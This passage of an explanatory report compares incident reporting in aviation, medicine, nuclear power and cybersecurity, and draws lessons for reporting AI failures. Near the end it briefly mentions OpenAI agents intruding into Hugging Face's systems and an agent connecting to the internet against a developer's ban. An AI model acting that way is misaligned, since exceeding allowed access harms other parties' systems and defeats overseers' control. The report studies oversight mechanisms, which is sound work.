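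The employee has 72 hours to report, normally to the employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days, and its final results normally within three months. The national authorities put the reports in a shared European repository, so that an authority in Finland can learn from an event in Portugal. Each country must also accept voluntary reports of events that are not on the list.

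People who have to report their own mistakes need some assurance about the consequences. The regulation therefore provides for a "just culture", in which employers and authorities do not punish staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. This should protect a mechanic who fits the wrong seal because two parts look alike and the manual is unclear, but not one who signs for an inspection that never took place.

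An employer may not penalise anyone on the basis of a report unless the person acted wilfully or seriously disregarded an obvious risk. The state may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it learned of only through the report. National criminal law still applies, so a controller who honestly reports an error may be protected from the employer and the aviation authority but not from a public prosecutor. How much this matters depends on the country.

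### One report through NASA's system

The third channel covers events that no list anticipated. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes one in CircleID's *Safe for Whom*. Another radio call blocked the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and Accascina flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. No harm resulted, but the same confusion could happen to another pilot with another aircraft in the way. Accascina reported the event to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA.

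A pilot who files with ASRS writes an account of the event and fills in an identification strip with contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly retired or working pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or the airlines at the same time. If the account describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the pilot's name attached. Otherwise an analyst may telephone the pilot for details. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that in 1979 analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those.

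NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and may replace an airport's name with "ZZZ". They combine several accounts of one event into a single record. They also code what contributed to the event and what stopped it from becoming an accident, as former ASRS director Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. For Accascina's flight, the contributing factors would presumably include similar phrases and overlapping transmissions. Finally, NASA destroys the original report.

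Only a minority of reports get this full treatment and appear in the public database. The Flight Safety Foundation put the share at about 13% in 2008–2011, and *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), put it at about 7% by 2018. NASA keeps only broad categories for the rest. It also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

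If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can remove it, though it can't order them to act. One alert in 2023 concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that it would enlarge a painted X and move it so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. AOPA describes another case, in which pilots reported being dazzled by mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert. Their reports led to an alert, and the information also reached the state's energy commission. The plant eventually repositioned the mirrors.

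The system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has sent more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Most reports now come through airlines, which forward them from their own reporting programmes. NASA's *Supporting Statement* (2025) put the expected yearly total at about 126,000 reports, with airlines forwarding 107,100 of them.

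### What the reporter gets in return

The date-stamped strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets four conditions. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets them out:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
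- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Pilots can file as often as they like without losing the waiver, but they lose it for five years after a finding of violation. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* points out that the waiver applies even when the FAA first learned of the event from someone else, such as a controller who saw it on radar. Pilots therefore have a strong reason to file promptly even when they know a controller noticed the mistake. The European promise is narrower, covering state proceedings only when the report was the authority's sole source.

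Reynard distinguishes this waiver, "transactional immunity", from "use immunity", the FAA's promise not to use the report itself as evidence. A regulation has backed that promise since 1979, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver but not without use immunity.

The original waiver was much broader, since one timely report protected everyone involved in the event, even people who had not filed. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing this "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it could not enforce its rules properly. Pilots' groups protested, and the two sides settled on the narrower version. Reynard, who ran the system for NASA, judged that keeping the broad waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme. The number of reports has grown enormously since,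 so the narrower waiver was evidently enough to keep people filing.

### Why the regulator does not receive the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport outside Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's history, United warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. Linda Connell, who ran the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) until 2018, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that United had also informed the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information".

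The FAA launched its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975, with a limited waiver of penalties. Connell says it received no reports in six months, while Eisenbraun describes the flow of reports as "light" and says the programme ran "without result". Pilots already distrusted the agency because they believed it had manipulated or left out data they supplied for an earlier FAA study of near collisions. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself if it wanted a reporting system.

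NASA had researchers who studied human error and no power to punish anyone. It took over the reporting scheme in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to Billings. This is about as close to an experiment as the history of incident reporting offers, since the same pilots were promised leniency both times but responded only when NASA, rather than the FAA, received the reports. However, the FAA also strengthened the incentives, agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database, and persuaded the main aviation organisations to recommend the scheme to their members. Any of these changes could account for some of the difference.

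The FAA pays for the system but still may not ask who filed a report. In 2021 the agency said there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA sought comments on the programme in 2025 and received 640, which it describes as overwhelmingly supportive. Several commenters gave NASA's independence as a reason to trust the programme.

### Has reporting made flying safer?

Flying has become safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated that a passenger's risk of dying was one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about 39 times lower. Figures for single years are much less informative because a few large crashes can outweigh everything else. Fatal airliner accidents fell from 15 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but deaths among passengers and crew rose from 268 to 420, according to Flight Safety Foundation's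 *2025 Safety Report* (2026).

ASRS began near the start of that long decline, but reporting is unlikely to account for all of it, because other safety measures were introduced over the same period. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are too close to the ground, which addresses the same danger directly. Over the following decades, airlines bought more reliable engines, trained crews in better simulators and installed equipment to prevent collisions.

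It is also hard to isolate the effect of reporting by subtracting that of technology, because some of the other changes drew on the reports. NASA says that its own programme, ASRS, was key to the development of crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and challenge errors. It also claims that ASRS had considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions at critical stages of a flight. Eisenbraun reports that when an advisory committee asked about the safety benefits in 1979, the aviation organisations named significant ones, while the FAA's answers were largely negative.

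Britain started a similar system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. Comparing countries would probably help little, because fatal airline accidents in any one country are too rare to provide much data and the airlines were all buying much the same aircraft.

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA advises against using them to infer trends in general, because many people who could report an event never do. In 2020 the number of reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. According to AIN (2025), when reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's own programme declined in 2025, the foundation suggested seasonal effects and better safety as possible reasons, but cautioned that staff might be reporting less.

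NASA tried to measure event rates more reliably by surveying pilots about events they had experienced. In 2009 a National Academies committee found the survey so deficient that it recommended against using the public data for rates or trends. Good coverage is possible for some events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that airlines and others reported 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, with at least ten other sources supplementing the main reporting system. Most hazards lack comparable sources for checking how complete the reports are.

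The best evidence for ASRS is that people removed hazards after its alerts, though this is more modest than the accident record. Billings found that in the first quarter NASA sent 130 alerts, got 108 replies and learned that action was under way on 70. Few incident databases could match that rate, but nobody can say how many of the 70 hazards would have caused a crash. Although the system has probably saved lives, Reynard wrote that it is "impossible to document a non-event", and NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable".

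### What AI lacks

The FAA can offer pilots leniency in exchange for reports because a pilot who breaks a rule can lose their licence, and with it the right to work. The engineers who build AI systems hold no such licence. A regulator could offer leniency to their companies instead, but that would protect the organisation, which has the most to hide, rather than the employee who saw the mistake.

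Accident investigators can also rely on recorders that the law requires in every airliner. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer's log of what a system received and did. Such a log can contain far more than a flight recorder, including every command an agent issued, but the developer generally decides what to record and how long to keep it.

The most serious difference may be that aviation has radar. In a reader comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that controllers can see what aircraft are doing without waiting for a report, whereas the public often learns of AI failures only when the companies choose to disclose them. Flores noted that the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion by OpenAI's agents on 16 July 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. Flores argued that lawmakers would find it hard to offer immunity to companies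 in that position.

Accascina replied that the industry exchange under discussion would at least provide a common system of record "rather than no system at all". That is true but does not answer the point about leverage. A pilot often files a report because someone else may already have seen the mistake, and a company lacks that motive when only it knows about a failure. The Hugging Face case suggests a partial substitute, since the victim noticed the intrusion on its own systems. Cloud providers and other companies that agents come into contact with could independently notice some failures, as controllers do in aviation.

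Advocates have a better answer: about 42% of ASRS reports involve no broken rule, according to AOPA, and so have nothing to do with penalties. Many people evidently report because they want someone to fix a hazard. Employees of AI companies might do the same if they trusted the recipient. Accascina thinks such trust requires a public body with no commercial interest and no power to punish, and criticises the industry proposal for leaving one out.

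Even a trusted recipient of incident reports would have trouble keeping an AI developer's identity secret. ASRS can hide one airline crew among thousands, and until 1995 it also removed the aircraft's make and model. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and if a description were detailed enough to be useful to the others, they might well recognise whose model it was. The recipient could withhold details, which would make the warning less useful, or wait until several companies had reported similar failures, which would delay it.

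## Medicine: finding danger signals in incomplete reports

Medical regulators receive far more reports than NASA does, but a single report usually proves less. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has processed about 6 million a year. A pilot who reports a confusing radio call generally knows what went wrong, but when a patient has a heart attack a week after starting a new drug, the doctor often can't tell whether the drug caused it. Regulators therefore look for a signal, a pattern in reports that suggests a new or growing danger and warrants investigation.

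### Who must report and who may

The FDA has long kept drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and device reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE). Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

| System | Who must report | Who may report | Usual deadline for companies |
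|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS (US drugs) | Drug companies | Health professionals and patients | 15 days for serious reactions not on the label |
| MAUDE (US devices) | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | Health professionals and patients | 30 days, or 5 working days for certain urgent risks |
| Yellow Card (UK) | Companies that sell medicines | Health professionals and patients | 15 days for serious suspected reactions |

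People can file a Yellow Card on suspicion, without proof. US device rules likewise require manufacturers to report any death or serious injury in which their product may have played a part. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

Hospitals have lighter reporting duties than manufacturers. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* explains that they must report a suspected device-related death to both the agency and the manufacturer, but a serious injury normally only to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions. Manufacturers, which have the most to lose from a bad record, therefore write most MAUDE reports (more than 95%, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals).

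### From a report to a warning or a recall

Suppose a pharmacist reports that a patient taking a new blood thinner has arrived at hospital with a bleeding stomach. Coders translate the description into a standard medical term, so that "stomach bleed" and "gastric haemorrhage" count as the same kind of event. They also look for duplicates, since the patient, the pharmacist and the company may all have reported the same case.

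Analysts then check whether the drug has more reports of bleeding than they would expect. If it does, reviewers read the individual cases to see whether the bleeding began after the patient started the drug, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and whether another illness or medicine could explain it. The FDA regularly publishes a list of the patterns it is examining, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. A drug's appearance on the list means only that the agency is looking into it.

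Most completed investigations lead to action. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) followed 603 potential signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021, the agency had resolved 413 and acted on 322 of those, nearly always by changing the drug's label. Stronger measures include restricting who may receive the drug and asking the company to withdraw it.

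With devices, the manufacturer normally investigates first and decides whether to recall the product. The FDA can order a recall but rarely does, according to CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry*, a critical paper from an advocacy think tank. A recall can mean a repair or a software update as well as a return. The FDA also publishes "Early Alerts" about some dangerous faults, and its *CDRH New* lists one from late August 2026 about a Boston Scientific catheter.

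### How analysts find a signal

Reports do not reveal how many people used a product, so analysts compare reports with other reports. They ask whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Suppose a database holds these reports:

| | Mention the harm | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other products | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

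The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of product A's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = (20 / 400) ÷ (100 / 10,000) = 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. The odds are the reports that mention the harm divided by those that don't:

ROR = (20 / 380) ÷ (100 / 9,900) ≈ 5.2

The two results are close because few reports mention the harm, and they would differ more if more reports did. If half of product A's reports and a quarter of the others mentioned it, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3.

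Small counts can produce large ratios by chance, so analysts also set a minimum number of reports and test for statistical significance. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Product A's chi-squared is about 54, well above the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for its PRR is about 3.1 to 8.0.

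Evans and colleagues tried these thresholds on Yellow Card reports about 15 new drugs and got 481 signals. About 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation. The method evidently works as a filter, since it flagged many real reactions, but people still had to sort the results.

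### Why the ratios do not measure risk

A PRR of 5 does not mean that product A's users are five times as likely to suffer the harm, and they may even be less likely to. Suppose 2 million people use product A and 5 million use the other products. Product A then has 10 reports of the harm per million users, while the others have 20. Its PRR is still 5 because it has far fewer reports overall, 200 per million users compared with 2,000 for the others.

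The calculation can't correct for missing exposure data because it doesn't use exposure. The FDA warns that its data can't be used to calculate how often an event occurs, and that a report reflects only the reporter's observations and opinions.

Publicity distorts the ratios further. If a television programme about product A prompts 20 more people to report the harm, the count rises to 40 out of 420 and the PRR jumps to 9.5, although the product is no more dangerous than before. Publicity about a competitor can have the opposite effect. If 400 extra reports of the same harm arrive about another product, the PRR for product A falls from 5.0 to about 1.04 and the signal disappears, which statisticians call masking.

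New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about thyroxine, a common thyroid medicine, in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed the tablets' inactive ingredients in 2007 and the news media reported patients' complaints, the centre received more than 1,400 in 18 months, according to *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009). Tests found nothing wrong with the tablets. This case was extreme, but Chen (2026) notes in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, a guide for device makers, that lawsuits and official warnings also raise the number of reports. A warning can therefore prompt reports that seem to confirm it.

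### How much goes unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need another way of finding the harms, such as intensive monitoring of patients or a search of their records. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that used such methods. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had never reached the reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings, but in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share unreported was still 85%.

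Missing reports don't necessarily distort a PRR. If people reported 6% of every kind of harm from every product, the ratio would stay the same and analysts would have fewer cases. In practice, people are more likely to report a surprising reaction to a new drug than a familiar reaction to an old one. A slow, ordinary-looking harm, such as a heart attack in an elderly patient, is particularly easy to miss.

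Hospitals' internal reporting systems have similar gaps. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had reviewers search the records of a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 for events in which care had harmed the patient, then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported those events. Staff had reported only 14%. They had not recognised 62% as reportable, and had failed to report another 25% of a kind they normally reported. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Confusion about what counted as harm seems to have mattered more here than fear of blame, which gets most of the attention in debates about reporting.

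The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018. The 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, counted events detected by other methods as well as those in incident reports, so the apparent improvement may partly reflect the broader measure. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured.

Manufacturers are legally required to report adverse events, but some of their reports are late or incomplete. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a 2025 study of more than 4.4 million initial reports that device manufacturers filed with MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71.0% of them within the 30-day limit and 13.6% late, including 9.1% that took more than six months. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted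 for more than half of the late reports, which suggests a regulator could fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. Reports about high-risk devices were late most often, at 22.4% of those with usable dates, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

The FDA has also let manufacturers combine many events in one summary report. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed that one such programme kept its reports out of the public database, and that manufacturers used it to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone. The agency closed that programme in 2019, but a new study described in Kenner (2026), *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, found that summary reporting had continued under exemptions the FDA never published.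 Of the summary reports, 57% identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% were wrongly labelled as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

The agency understandably accepts summaries, since it receives more than 2 million device reports a year and says it reviews them all. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar reporting system for AI. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they would start with a narrow set of compulsory reports, because broad or ambiguous reporting requirements could overwhelm the system with poor data.

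### Searching health records instead of waiting for reports

Active surveillance avoids many of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. Investigators search records that hospitals and insurers already keep, count everyone who received a product, and see how many later suffered the harm. FAERS and MAUDE don't record how many people were exposed to a product, but investigators using active surveillance have that number and can calculate the rate of harm.

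The FDA's system is called Sentinel. In 2007 Congress told the agency to build a network covering at least 100 million patients by 2012. Participating insurers and health systems keep their own data but arrange it in the same format. To study a question, the FDA's researchers send each partner the same program. Each partner runs it and normally returns summary results, so the FDA doesn't have to collect everyone's medical records in one place.

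An early test concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010. The agency soon received many more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older alternative. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) used Sentinel's pilot network to compare new users of the two drugs. Bleeding in the brain or the digestive tract was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among the warfarin users. Warfarin probably had fewer reports because doctors had known for decades that it causes bleeding and seldom reported it.

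That comparison did not adjust for differences between the two groups, such as age. *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients* (Graham et al., 2015) made those adjustments in a study of about 134,000 older patients. Dabigatran users had 66% less bleeding inside the skull but 28% more major bleeding in the digestive tract. The raw reports had been misleading about the overall danger, and the first search had been misleading about one kind of bleeding.

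Sentinel is also limited by what its records contain. Insurers' claims usually show which drug a patient collected, but they rarely identify the exact model of a device and are even less likely to show which version of an AI program read a patient's scan. Someone must also usually choose a harm to look for, which is one reason regulators still collect reports. Dhodapkar and colleagues examined 76 resolved signals from 2014–2015 and found relevant Sentinel assessments for only four.

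### What MAUDE contains about AI devices

AI-enabled medical devices include programs that look for tumours on scans and apps that interpret blood sugar readings. The FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 such devices by early December 2025. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that researchers had evaluated only three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Any problems with the others will mostly have to come to light during use.

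MAUDE has provided little help so far. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices, an average of barely more than one per device. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this doesn't fit their own breakdown, in which the four largest product types account for 82%. By either figure, the reports are highly concentrated. Babic and colleagues note that this may only mean that a few manufacturers are unusually diligent about reporting.

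Many of the reports have little to do with AI. One user of the glucose monitor had tested with an expired strip. A heart-scan service gave a patient a false all-clear, and the manufacturer investigated and blamed a human analyst. MAUDE lists two of the 943 events as deaths, and in both cases the person reporting gave no reason to think the device was responsible.

Basic facts were also missing more often than in device reports generally:

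| Information | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from device reports overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Location matters in reports of AI failures because a program trained on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's. If the reports omit it, an analyst can't tell whether the failures cluster in one hospital.

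Better forms would not solve the larger problem that some AI failures are invisible in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since it left a 20% chance of that. But if the program gives the same estimate to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high, even though a doctor who sees only one of those patients has no malfunction to report.

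Declining accuracy is hard to report for the same reason. Suppose a program finds 95 of every 100 strokes when hospitals first install it, but only 85 after they buy different scanners. Missed strokes have tripled, from 5 to 15 in every 100, but each one looks just like the misses the manufacturer disclosed at the start. Poor performance in one ethnic group is similarly hard to report when the program works well on average. Doctors may also stop using an unhelpful program without telling anyone, because being useless isn't a reportable event.

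Reporters evidently often can't find a suitable problem code on the form. According to FDA data, 13,293 device reports received between June and October 2026 were marked with a code meaning that no appropriate problem term was available, more than the 10,231 marked as a computer software problem. These figures cover all devices and don't show how many reports involved AI.

Babic and colleagues suggest that every quarter, manufacturers check the device's performance and report significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which customers use it. This would work much better for detecting gradual failures than waiting for an injury. It would also require hospitals to tell the manufacturer each patient's eventual diagnosis, which many are probably not equipped to do.

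Recalls offer a rough check on how much the reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices published in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the recalled devices. The search may have missed some reports because it relied on the names of devices and manufacturers. Even so, about half of the recalls seem to have begun with something other than a public report, such as the manufacturer's own testing or a customer's complaint.

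The study also found that 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study were recalled, against 2.6% of those with one. The size and even the direction of the effect were uncertain in the statistical model that accounted for other differences between devices, so the gap is a weaker argument for testing before release than it appears.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Britain tightened its medical device rules on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers selling in Great Britain must now report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, down from 30. They have 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. They must also report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of lesser incidents. These reports could reveal that a program is becoming less accurate, provided that the manufacturer measures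 its accuracy. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It replaced FAERS immediately, and the agency planned to move MAUDE's device reports into it by the end of May. Chen says this happened on schedule, although an FDA page on device reporting still directs readers to MAUDE. The seven older databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the agency expects to save about $120 million over five years.

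According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), AEMS publishes reports in "near real-time", whereas FAERS was updated quarterly. Outside researchers can therefore notice patterns months earlier, including false ones. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official quoted by Chen, objected that reporting "should not be a crowdsourcing proposition". AEMS does not address late or missing reports, and it still lacks exposure data.

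The FDA has made no new rules for generative AI devices, but on 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. One of the agency's concerns is that many such devices will run on another company's general-purpose model. If that company updates the model, the device may start to behave differently even though its manufacturer changed nothing. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect such updates and respond to them.

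In its discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for strong monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments on the paper. The exchange could be reasonable if manufacturers had to track accuracy continuously and compare their devices' answers with patients' eventual diagnoses. Waiting for reports to arrive in MAUDE or its successor would not justify the added uncertainty, since Ren and colleagues found no MAUDE reports about 29 of the 43 recalled AI devices.

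## Nuclear power, cyberattacks and automated cars: fixed reporting triggers

Regulators can list events that a company must report whatever their cause, such as an air bag inflating. This avoids much of the judgement that drug reports require, because it is clear whether an air bag inflated. A similar rule for the hospital chatbot might require its supplier to report every answer above the safe maximum dose, even if the nurse caught the error. The United States uses such triggers for nuclear reactors and automated cars. Both the US and the EU have adopted looser versions for cyberattacks.

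### A telephone call, then a written report

US reactor operators follow two reporting rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One of them, 10 CFR 50.72, published on eCFR as *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, requires them to contact the NRC's operations centre through a dedicated emergency system. In a declared emergency, they must do so within an hour. In 2000, the NRC set deadlines of four or eight hours for less urgent events. Operators had four hours to report an automatic shutdown of a running reactor and eight to report sending a contaminated worker to an outside hospital.

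The companion rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires the operator to submit a written report within 60 days of discovering the event, according to eCFR's *Licensee event report system*. The operator must explain the cause, assess how dangerous the event was and describe what it is doing to prevent another. The NRC uses the telephone call to decide whether to send help, and other engineers can learn from the written report.

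The nuclear triggers include near misses. A reactor's operator must report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. This is possible because each reactor's licence specifies which equipment must work and under what conditions. Few AI systems have limits that precise, but some do. If a developer has forbidden an agent to connect to the internet from its test environment, a rule could require a report whenever the agent connects.

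Fixed triggers also catch many events that turn out not to matter. The NRC amended both rules in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) to cut reports of events with "little or no safety significance". The industry's trade association later asked it to drop immediate notices for everything short of an emergency, and the NRC agreed to consider this in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). The NRC would still hear of many such events quickly because it keeps inspectors at every plant. A regulator of AI companies without inspectors on site would lose much more by dropping immediate notices.

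### Grading events and passing on the lessons

Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how severe a nuclear event is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the scale in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event by the radiation that reached people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. A near miss can therefore get a fairly high rating. A fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant in 1989 released no radiation, but it disabled safety systems, and the IAEA lists it at level 3.

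Early severity grades can be badly wrong. Japan provisionally put the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, raised it to 5 within a week, and raised it to 7, the maximum, a month after the accident began. A severity scale for AI would have the same problem. It would also lack a common unit for comparing, for example, a leaked database with a wrong diagnosis, whereas nuclear officials can compare many events by radiation dose.

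The US nuclear industry began sharing its lessons systematically only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Engineers at the manufacturer urged their colleagues to warn customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. When a valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

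US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its staff select the events that matter to other plants, write up the lessons and send them to every operator. Teams that include engineers from rival companies then visit each plant, usually every couple of years, and check, among other things, whether it has acted on the lessons. Most reporting systems lack this follow-up visit. INPO also grades each plant, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

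INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. A public interest group sued to see INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Confidentiality probably makes the engineers franker, but the public has to trust that plants respond to the evaluations, and they don't always. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant for years. Peer pressure seems to work best when a regulator with legal powers backs it, and AI companies planning their own exchange should take this into account.

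### Cyberattacks: 72 hours in America, 24 in Europe

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report a serious cyberattack to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours. They must report any ransom payment within 24 hours. They must update the first report whenever they learn something substantial, until they tell CISA that they have resolved the incident. They must also preserve the relevant data.

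None of these duties applies yet, because they start on dates that CISA's final rule will set. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. It estimated that the rule would cost industry about $1.4 billion, and many commenters asked for a narrower scope and less work. CISA held further public meetings in June 2026. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), lawyers at Covington examined these meetings for clues to the final text. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organisations still report voluntarily, more than four years after Congress created the duty.

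The trigger is also less clear-cut than an inflated air bag. The 72 hours begin when the organisation "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred, and the law defines such incidents with phrases like "substantial loss of confidentiality". Two honest security teams could disagree about whether an attack qualifies or when the 72 hours began. The law excludes simulated attacks requested by the system's owner, which would otherwise produce many false alarms. An AI reporting rule would need a similar exclusion for red-teaming, drafted carefully to address tests that affect other people's systems.

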